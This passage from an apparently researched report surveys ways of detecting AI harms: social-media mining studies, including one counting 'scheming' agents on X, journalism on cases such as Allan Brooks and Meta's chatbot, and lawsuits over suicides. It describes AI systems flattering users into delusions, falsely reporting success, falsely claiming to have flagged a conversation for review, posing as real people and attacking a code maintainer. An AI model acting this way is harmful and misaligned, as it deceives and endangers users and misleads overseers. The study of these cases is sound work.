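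To check the filter in step 2, two researchers read 50 posts it had kept and 50 it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 were about AI harms, which gives a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of 0.70. Only one of the rejected posts should have been kept, so the filter caught 35 of the 36 relevant posts in the sample, a recall (also called sensitivity) of 0.97.

That recall figure is too high for the full collection, because the filter rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If 1 in 50 of the roughly 5.1 million rejected posts was relevant, the filter missed about 100,000, and the recall was

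(0.70 × 575,000) / (0.70 × 575,000 + 0.02 × 5,125,000) ≈ 0.80.

Even this estimate is uncertain because it depends on a single error. If the filter should have kept 5% of the posts it rejected, which the sample doesn't rule out, recall was only about 0.61.

At a precision of 0.70, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts were not about AI harms. Rowe and colleagues expected the later sorting to remove such posts, but only about 22,000 ended up under "Other", so many of the rest probably remain in the named categories.

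### What an expert list had missed

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, an expert list of 24 types of risk. The Reddit categories fully covered 13 of these, partly covered eight and missed three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some posts mentioned these three subjects, but too few to form a category. People rarely trace society-wide harms to a particular product, and more than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the person writing.

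The overlap is weak evidence that the method can discover harms independently, because Gemini was probably trained on many expert lists. The additions are more interesting and include algorithms that set unfair pay for delivery drivers and other gig workers, and extra work for employees whose managers impose AI tools too early.

The Reddit categories also split privacy, which is largely a single entry on MIT's list, into four subcategories. In one post, a user described watching a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot to fix a database query. That conversation might have looked like routine programming help to the chatbot's developer. The colleague had no complaint, and the customers presumably didn't know about it.

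### Grief over withdrawn companions

Another added subcategory was grief over losing an AI companion or over a change in its personality. It included about 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, and more than half of them came from three forums about ChatGPT and the companion app Character.AI.

The posts peaked in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and temporarily withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller peaks coincided with Character.AI's age restrictions in October 2025 and its removal of older models the following spring. One user mourned a model that had been a companion for six months. Another didn't want an "AI friend" and only missed the old model's tone. Both posts are examples of the same subcategory, so 8,500 is not a count of grieving people. Some people may also have posted several times, and many others will have posted nothing.

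Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this harm in any expert taxonomy they reviewed, although they cite earlier research warning that changes to companion apps could cause distress. Developers who relied on those taxonomies could therefore miss the harm. They could also easily miss it when testing a new model, because the harm comes from taking the old one away. If an update changed how "Martin" wrote to the widow in Leeds, the new model could pass every safety test and she might still feel that she had lost him again. The posts suggest fairly simple remedies, such as advance notice, a gradual retirement and a readable copy of old chats.

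### From months to days?

Rowe and colleagues conclude that their method cuts the time needed to detect a harm "from months to days", but their weekly counts show only that people began posting within days of a model's withdrawal. The team ran its models in August 2026, a year after the first peak. It derived the grief subcategory from all 18 months of posts, including those from the second peak, and already knew when OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o. OpenAI noticed the reaction without the method and restored the model soon after users protested.

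The choice of forums also makes the reported rise in complaints about AI agents in early 2026 harder to interpret. The team selected the forums where AI harms came up most often in May and June 2026. Such forums would tend to show growth up to then even if complaints across Reddit had stayed level, and the selection might miss a forum that had many complaints in early 2025 but later went quiet.

A fair test would fix the forums and the method in advance, run the system every week and record each alarm before anyone knew the explanation. It would also have to count false alarms. Tracking 47 subcategories for 78 weeks produces 3,666 weekly counts. If ordinary variation set off an alarm in 1% of them, there would be about 37 false alarms, or two a month. A safety team could investigate that many, but the system would be of little use if real harms produced only one alarm a year. The test would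 also need to include harms that build up gradually, because sudden product changes are the easiest events to detect.

### Counting misbehaving agents on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for a narrower type of failure. They searched X for signs of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developer or user did not intend. They also counted "scheming-related" behavior, which may involve only the concealment or only the unintended goal.

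Between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026, the researchers collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap model reduced these to 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence, and 895 posts scored at least 5. After they merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents remained.

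A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which scheming-related behavior seems more likely than an ordinary error. An incident can score 5 even if the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the source is somewhat doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5 and only 30 scored 7 or more. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would have cut the total to 182.

The highest score, an 8, went to an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a popular programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Its owner later shared its instructions, which had not explicitly called for such a post.

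To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude's agreement with their consensus (0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was slightly higher than their agreement with each other (0.70). This shows that Claude can read a post much as an expert would, but neither Claude nor an expert can tell whether the screenshot is genuine. Links to chats are harder to fake, but they don't cover most agents' work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that the most damaging incidents, such as deleted databases, may have been misunderstandings rather than scheming.

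Other collections use different rules and reach very different totals. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes only cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. Atherton (2025) summarizes three months of entries in the AI Incident Database, which covers AI harms of every kind. The OECD's monitor recorded the whole X study as a single entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026).

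| Collection | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Distinct events on X that scored at least 5 out of 9, over five months | 698 |
| METR | Agents acting clearly against a user's intention | 44 |
| Atherton | AI incidents of all kinds logged from August to October 2025 | 101 |
| OECD | The X study as one news event | 1 |

Trends are easier to compare than totals if the counting rules stay the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold rise, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. So more talk about scheming can't easily explain the increase, but more use of agents could. Several popular agents came out during those months, and if use had grown fivefold, incidents per use would not have risen. The researchers list this possibility, along with changes in what people report.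 Common Dreams nevertheless reported that chatbots were scheming "nearly five times as often" as in October.

The project has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reported more than 300 cases in July, almost twice as many as in June. But the original study counted 319 in the month to March 12. Unless the counting rules changed, the number must have fallen sharply by June before rising again, so the increase from June to July is weak evidence of a longer trend.

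### People who don't post

Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and Rowe and colleagues did not systematically test their method in other languages. Technology professionals and AI enthusiasts are overrepresented on X, which makes it useful for finding misbehaving coding agents but poor for learning about chatbots in clinics or schools. Even so, many programmers can't share what happened at work because their employers require confidentiality.

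The studies' own selection rules exclude more people. The Reddit collection only included people who wrote at least 50 words in one of 1,000 forums, and the X collection generally only included posts with a picture or a chat link. An older man who asks a chatbot about his heart pills by voice, in Portuguese, and follows bad advice would probably appear in neither. If his daughter later worked out what had happened, she might tell his doctor instead of posting about it.

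## Investigative journalism as an early detector

If that man's daughter told a reporter instead, the reporter could read his chats, talk to his doctor and ask the company for an explanation. Reporters rely mainly on tips from users and families, leaked documents, test accounts and full chat transcripts to find harms that AI companies have not disclosed.

### A family's tip

In March 2025, 76-year-old Thongbue Wongbandue packed a suitcase in New Jersey to visit a woman in New York who was actually Big sis Billie, a chatbot Meta had created for Facebook Messenger. He had suffered a stroke years earlier and had recently gotten lost in his own neighborhood. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark and died three days later. His family found his messages with the chatbot on his phone and shared them with Jeff Horwitz of Reuters, whose story is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz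 and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

The exchange ran to about 1,000 words. Wongbandue wrote that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot insisted that it was and gave him an address and a door code. Meta's log would contain the exchange but not his fall. Horwitz connected the two through the family's account of the evening, a tracking tag in Wongbandue's jacket and the death certificate.

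Meta declined to comment on the death. A Reuters reporter tried Billie and other Meta characters four months after the death, and they still often suggested meeting in person and claimed to be real people.

Some tips come from users, occasionally on a chatbot's advice. According to The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch*, ChatGPT repeatedly advised people caught up in conspiracy thinking or distress to email Kashmir Hill of The New York Times. In June 2025 Hill wrote about one user, a Manhattan accountant named Torres, who had come to believe he was living in a simulation. ChatGPT told him that the world "was built to contain you," according to a passage quoted by Longreads (2025).

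### Meta's written rules

On August 14, 2025, the day he told Wongbandue's story, Horwitz also published the contents of a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and defined which chatbot replies Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

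The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." They also allowed it to say that healing crystals are a typical treatment for advanced colon cancer, because no rule required accuracy. They did not prohibit a chatbot from claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet.

The leaked document made it possible to tell whether Meta's chatbots were breaking the company's rules or following them, which neither a transcript nor a test chat could have shown. Willison (2025) called documents like this some of the best documentation of how such systems can be expected to behave. But the leak didn't show how many children had had the kinds of conversations the rules allowed.

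Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on children earlier in August, Meta called them erroneous and removed them in less than two weeks, before publication. It kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role-play with adults, and declined to share the revised document.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported in April that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages, according to a story carried by LexisNexis. Senator Edward Markey had written to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the company's chatbots in September 2023, according to a footnote in his office's *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*. Yet the rule stayed in place until a reporter had a copy of it.

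### Posing as a user

A reporter with a test account can look for a harm without waiting for a victim or a leak. Advocacy groups use the same method. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests that Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute ran before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked for 15 minutes about harming herself, and the linked parent account received no alert. On another account, a 30-minute conversation that included a plan to die also triggered no alert.

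The institute judged the product an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). OpenAI disputed whether the accounts had been linked for long enough. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning, so the alerts did not always fail. Scripted tests can show that a safeguard fails under stated conditions, but not how often it fails for real teenagers.

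Companies can also learn what outsiders test. Other Meta documents that Reuters obtained, about scam advertisements, describe staff repeating the searches they expected regulators to run and deleting the scams they found, to make them "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists." Meta said this was not misleading because it also removed the ads from its platforms. A chatbot developer could similarly fix the responses to the exact prompts in a news story but not to close variants, so reporters have good reason to leave some prompts unpublished and test them again later.

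Developers run such tests on one another. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation which found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex. A company that finds a dangerous reply this way may know about a harm long before the rival's users do.

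### Allan Brooks's transcript

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next 21 days and 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered mathematics that could take down the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. This was a case of chatbot-reinforced delusions (false fixed beliefs that a chatbot encourages or helps to build), which the press calls "AI psychosis".

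Brooks later described his experience on Reddit, which led The New York Times to contact him, and he gave its reporters his full chat history. Their analysis, which DT Next republished as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, covers more than 5,000 exchanges, in which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million. The reporters read hundreds of pages, used AI systems to summarize each day's conversation, and wrote code to check their statistics.

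They also sent excerpts to experts. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, placed the turning point early, when ChatGPT called a vague remark about physics "incredibly insightful." The mathematician Terence Tao was unconvinced by the formulas and the programs meant to prove them. ChatGPT had started by writing real code to break encryption, but when that made little progress, it falsely reported success.

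To test whether other chatbots would have behaved differently, the reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of fewer than 20 messages and had each write the next reply. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation they started. Yet when Brooks himself had described his discovery to Gemini in a new chat, it had put the chance that the story was true at close to 0%, which helped to end his delusion.

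This suggests that the earlier conversation mattered more than the brand of chatbot. But the excerpts already contained ChatGPT's flattery, so the test can't show whether Claude or Gemini would have led Brooks into the delusion.

Even with the full transcript available, people disagreed about Brooks's case. The psychiatrist Nina Vasan, who reviewed hundreds of pages, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and considered his cannabis use significant. Brooks disagreed about the cannabis, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

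OpenAI told the Times that it was investing in better model behavior. In August, the week the story appeared, the company announced better detection of distress and reminders to take breaks, and released GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic. These changes came more than two months after Brooks's delusion ended. OpenAI announced the distress measures before the story ran, so publication can't have caused them, although reporters' questions may have added to the pressure.

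### A second reading of the same log

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the Times story, obtained the transcript and published his own analysis that October. *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports Adler's finding that, after Brooks realized what had happened, ChatGPT told him it had submitted "multiple critical flags" and marked the conversation for human review. ChatGPT could do neither, as OpenAI confirmed when Adler asked.

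A false promise like this can discourage the complaints that would expose the harm, because a user who thinks the company already knows has less reason to contact it. Brooks still wrote to the company repeatedly. Adler found that most of the replies were generic or irrelevant, and some offered advice on personalization settings. One support agent eventually acknowledged a "critical failure in the safeguards."

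Adler also applied classifiers from OpenAI's own research to 200 of ChatGPT's messages. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was special, according to aggregoctt's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, a copy of a TechCrunch report. Adler concluded that OpenAI had tools capable of detecting the problem but had not connected them to its safety response. We would also need the classifiers' scores for ordinary conversations to know how well they would have singled out Brooks. If a chat about recipes also scored 85% for agreement, that score would not distinguish his conversation from an ordinary one.

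OpenAI responded that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved its replies to people in distress.

### What reporters learn that logs don't contain

An investigation in September 2026 revealed a harm that no search of conversations could find, because it came from how OpenAI handled them. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, used leaked internal documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' chats to improve OpenAI's models, and that some chats contained sensitive personal information. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), published two days later, reported that the chats were anonymized but that OpenAI acknowledged some sensitive information might remain visible. This acknowledgement is less than a change in practice, but it gives users information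 they can act on.

Reporters can also find out what a company knew. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025 from people who thought ChatGPT was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, reporters learned that OpenAI's staff had urged notifying the police, which its leaders did not always do, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces New Scrutiny Over Missed Police Alerts*.

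Some of the people in these stories could never have complained. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. A complaint system would have had no record of her, and she could not have answered a follow-up survey.

### Who gets into the news

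News coverage favors sudden and extreme harm because it makes a better story. A man who thinks he can take down the internet is more likely to be covered than one who gradually stops calling his friends. Coverage also favors the places where reporters work. All the individual cases above come from the United States and Canada, but Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's statement that by May 2025 ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones.

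Famous products get more attention partly because they have more users. The Times noted that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users while its competitors had tens of millions. If a rival with 30 million users harmed people at the same rate, 50 known ChatGPT cases would correspond to about two at the rival, and reporters could easily miss both.

Each published story also prompts more people to report their experiences. A man named James still believed that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across the article about Brooks. He told Michigan Public that he realized a few paragraphs in that the same thing had happened to him. Reporters also ask for such accounts directly. For example, 404 Media printed a request for readers' experiences of "AI psychosis" inside an article on the subject. As with complaints, a rise in reported cases after a big story is poor evidence that the harm is spreading.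 It isn't evidence that people are making up cases either, since James's delusion had begun before he read the article.

The same few cases can also look like more evidence than they are when several sources repeat them. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues discussed Brooks as one of several psychiatric cases, citing press reports. A reader who treated the press coverage and their discussion as independent sources would count Brooks twice.

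### Is it a panic over rare events?

Critics object that such coverage alarms people about something that almost never happens. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes AI psychosis as affecting "very few people as far as anyone knows." A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* adds that the press neglects the benefits of chatbots. In one study, 3% of the chatbot users interviewed said, without being asked, that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide.

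The point about benefits is fair, because families seldom contact reporters when a suicide is averted. But the study's data come from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the users' statements can't establish what they would otherwise have done. The benefits also don't excuse the failures, unless fixing the failures would remove the benefits too.

News reports can't show whether these harms are rare or common. By November 2025 the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Dividing 50 by 800 million weekly users gives 1 in 16 million, but 50 counts only the people one newspaper managed to find. OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania implied 560,000 people a week.

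That estimate includes people who would have been ill anyway, but it shows that conversations with people in this condition are common enough to need a safeguard. Other records support the reporting more directly. Clinicians' notes at Vanderbilt described 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported harm. These logs confirm what such conversations are like, but they cannot be used to estimate how many there are.

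The reporting on Meta also held up. Meta authenticated the document, and the story carried by LexisNexis later quoted Nick Clegg, a former senior Meta executive, worrying internally that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the company's AI companions.

Other alarming stories did not hold up as well. Google said some of the AI Overviews answers repeated in news reports had never appeared, and the founder of PocketOS recovered the database that an agent had deleted. Those stories began with a screenshot and a post, whereas Horwitz had a document that Meta confirmed and the Times had Brooks's full chat history.

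## What lawsuits bring to light

A court can order a company to hand over internal documents that reporters can only ask for. A lawsuit also forces the company to respond to detailed claims about a particular person. Much of this evidence comes out years after the harm, and a settlement can keep some of it private permanently.

### From complaint to settlement

In the US, a lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs describe what happened and say which laws they think the company broke. In chatbot cases, the complaint usually quotes the user's chats, which relatives may have found on a phone. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records. A judge can widen that duty, as one did in the New York Times case by ordering OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

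The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case. To decide, the judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and considers only whether the law would then give them a remedy. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. The company may have to hand over safety reviews and internal emails, but these go to the opposing lawyers, often under a confidentiality order.

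Expert witnesses then write reports and face questions from the other side. A psychiatrist might address whether the conversations contributed to a death, and an engineer might address whether a simple safeguard would have interrupted those conversations.

| Stage | What the public can learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The plaintiffs' account, with selected chats | The other chats; blacked-out passages |
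| Company's response | Its defenses and its own selection of facts | Evidence filed under seal |
| Discovery | Little, until a lawyer files a document in open court | Most internal documents and testimony |
| Experts and trial | Competing explanations of the cause | Exhibits that the judge seals |
| Settlement | That the case is over | The terms, and documents that nobody filed |

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

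Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, learned only afterward about his relationship with a Character.AI chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its two founders, as well as Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

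In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Megan Garcia said the chatbot her son used had presented itself as a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). On his last night, he asked what would happen if he came home to it right away, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Neither message mentions suicide, so a classifier could easily have missed the danger.

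The lawsuit also revealed that he had written other messages in his final minutes. Garcia's lawyers had read them, but a year after she sued, Garcia still could not read them because Character Technologies claimed they were trade secrets.

The company argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. A commentary from AEI, a think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts had consistently dismissed such claims against media and technology companies, even when the speech allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that the app was not a product under product liability law. Google said it had not made or distributed the app.

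In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned alleged design defects, such as a lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than the ideas it expressed. A claim about design gives the plaintiff a reason to demand the company's design records.

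Critics thought the ruling went too far. A case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls the court's First Amendment analysis "cursory". In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the ruling would encourage more suits, which might fail or might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry."

No court tested Garcia's claims against evidence. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a summary of court records on an app maker's website, reports that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle. On October 15 the plaintiffs dismissed the case permanently. The terms are not in the public record, and an Orlando law firm that wanted a share of the fees complained that it had not been told them either, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. A filing in a related New York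 case mentions a "global settlement" with "numerous claimants", so outsiders don't know how many families settled.

The suit still led several states to investigate Character.AI, and they found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Forty attorneys general have asked for protections in any sale, because a buyer could acquire users' private chats about their mental health.

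### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, and that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, discussed methods with him and helped him plan his death.

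If those counts are right, ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as Adam did. But a reply urging him to call a suicide hotline would also count as a mention. The allegation about monitoring is more serious, because it implies that OpenAI's software had detected the danger while the conversations continued.

OpenAI gave its own count in November, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Both counts could be correct, but neither measures how the rest of the replies affected him.

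OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It cited messages in which Adam said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm, since its terms forbid asking about suicide or self-harm, TechSpot reported. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to PC Gamer.

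The misuse defense is a weak argument about safety, whatever its legal merits. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats, so a developer has to expect such conversations. The argument about earlier suicidal thoughts is stronger, but it does not show that ChatGPT made no difference, because a person already at risk may be easier to harm.

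Each side accuses the other of leaving things out. OpenAI (2025) said that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. In December it added that the family wanted only a portion to stay sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. Publishing the rest would let outsiders check both sides' quotations.

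According to Moen, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury as of October 25, 2026. The Raines' claims about OpenAI's design choices and the cause of their son's death are therefore still allegations. OpenAI made its clearest admission about ChatGPT's design outside court, writing in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

### From suicide to violence and medical advice

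An early claim about violence to others came in December 2024, when two Texas families sued Character Technologies, alleging among other things that a chatbot had encouraged a child to kill his parents, according to Law360's *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC*. The families also settled.

On one day in November 2025, plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California. Four were about people who had died by suicide. The other three came from survivors who blamed ChatGPT for delusions or other psychological harm, including Allan Brooks, whose transcript The New York Times had analyzed. The suits also alleged that ChatGPT had made users emotionally dependent on it.

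*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counted more than 20 pending suits against OpenAI by June 2026. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

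Other suits concern medical advice. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a pastor says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

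In October 2026 the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family says he had no history of mental health problems, so OpenAI could not easily use the defense it used against the Raines. In another, Mariah Hill alleges that ChatGPT exploited her longing to communicate with a dead loved one and that she developed psychosis. Her case resembles the Leeds widow's.

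Lawyers have found plaintiffs with a wider range of injuries, but the order of these suits doesn't show the order in which the harms began. A lawyer needs a serious injury, a client willing to sue and usually a surviving chat log. Lawyers may also have brought more kinds of claims because Garcia's claims had survived the motion to dismiss, as Goldman predicted.

### The states' cases

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The lawsuit accuses Character Technologies of misleading parents and children about the safety of its app, Character.AI. A state suing for deception can generally win without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death, so the most important evidence is what the company knew and what it told the public.

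Kentucky had blacked out many of its specific allegations. On October 7 it filed an unredacted version, which Horwitz (2026) described in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In chats from 2025, one bot allegedly insulted a user's appearance and recommended starvation, and another encouraged a user who was considering self-harm. It is unclear how these chats came about or how old all the users were.

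In the most revealing item, a March 2025 email to the company's help center, a user reported that a chatbot had mocked their mental illness and suggested suicide. If the email is genuine, the company had a specific warning that it could have checked against its logs. The email became public 19 months later, and it does not show whether anyone senior read it.

Character Technologies has said it prioritizes users' safety, and Google denies any role in developing the chatbots. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behavior in October 2026 and could not. But Character Technologies had added safeguards by then, so the test is weak evidence of how the app behaved in 2025.

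In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also names Sam Altman as a defendant. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT overly agreeable to win users' trust, that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage violence or self-harm, and that the company failed to disclose known risks. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to share personal information while sometimes discouraging them from telling their families, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*.

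The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want limits on developing self-improving AI unless a company can show that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That demand goes far beyond the injuries described in the suits. OpenAI said that "no system can be perfect" in a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users.

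### What a case can prove

A lawsuit can combine a person's chats, medical history and relatives' testimony with the company's own records, which no other source in this field does. Each side also has a strong motive to expose the other's mistakes. But lawyers choose severe cases with sympathetic plaintiffs, so dozens of suits against a company with more than a billion users can't show whether a harm is rare.

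Even a verdict could leave considerable doubt about whether a chatbot contributed to a death, because the plaintiff in a US civil case generally has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. If ten juries each correctly judged that there was a 60% chance that a chatbot had contributed to a death, we would expect about four of the verdicts to be wrong. A chatbot can also contribute to one death while preventing others, so verdicts can't show its overall effect on suicide.

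Lawsuits are also slow. Garcia's took nearly two years from filing to dismissal and ended without a finding on the facts. By then the company had restricted open-ended chats for minors.

### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

A company that studies its users may create evidence against itself. The states accuse OpenAI of hiding known risks, which it could do only if it had discovered them. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI's defense is that it could not have known, which would be harder to argue if its staff had read the gunman's chats.

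Suppose a fault injures 100 people a year, and ten of them sue and win. Each award is $1 million if the company didn't know about the fault and $2 million if it did. A company that never looks for the fault pays $10 million. If it spends $1 million on a study, finds the fault and prevents 50 of the injuries, it faces five awards of $2 million and pays $11 million in total, $1 million more than if it had never looked.

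The usual reply is that ignorance is a poor defense once a harm is foreseeable, because negligence law also covers what a company should have known. If courts awarded $2 million whether or not the company knew of the harm, the company that never looked would pay $20 million, and the study would save it $9 million. Garcia's lawyers argued that the harm was foreseeable. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) describes the harms to young people as foreseeable and says the defendants had a duty to prevent them.

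This reply is convincing for harms that have already been identified. In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies urging stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs. A company that received the letter can hardly claim a year later that such harm was unforeseeable.

The reply is much weaker for harms that nobody has described yet, which are the ones most worth searching the logs for. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later repair as proof of negligence or a defect, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. But that rule generally doesn't protect the internal study that showed the repair was needed. Lawmakers could give some protection to companies that look for new harms and report them promptly, or they could require companies to report, as drug makers must. A reporting duty alone would leave a gap, because a company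 could comply without looking for harms if it had none to report.

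## Harms seen first by people outside the conversation

A boy who uses an AI app to turn a classmate's photo into a fake nude gets what he asked for, so he has no reason to complain. The girl in the photo has no account with the app and no chat to report. A developer that searched its logs for unhappy users would miss this harm.

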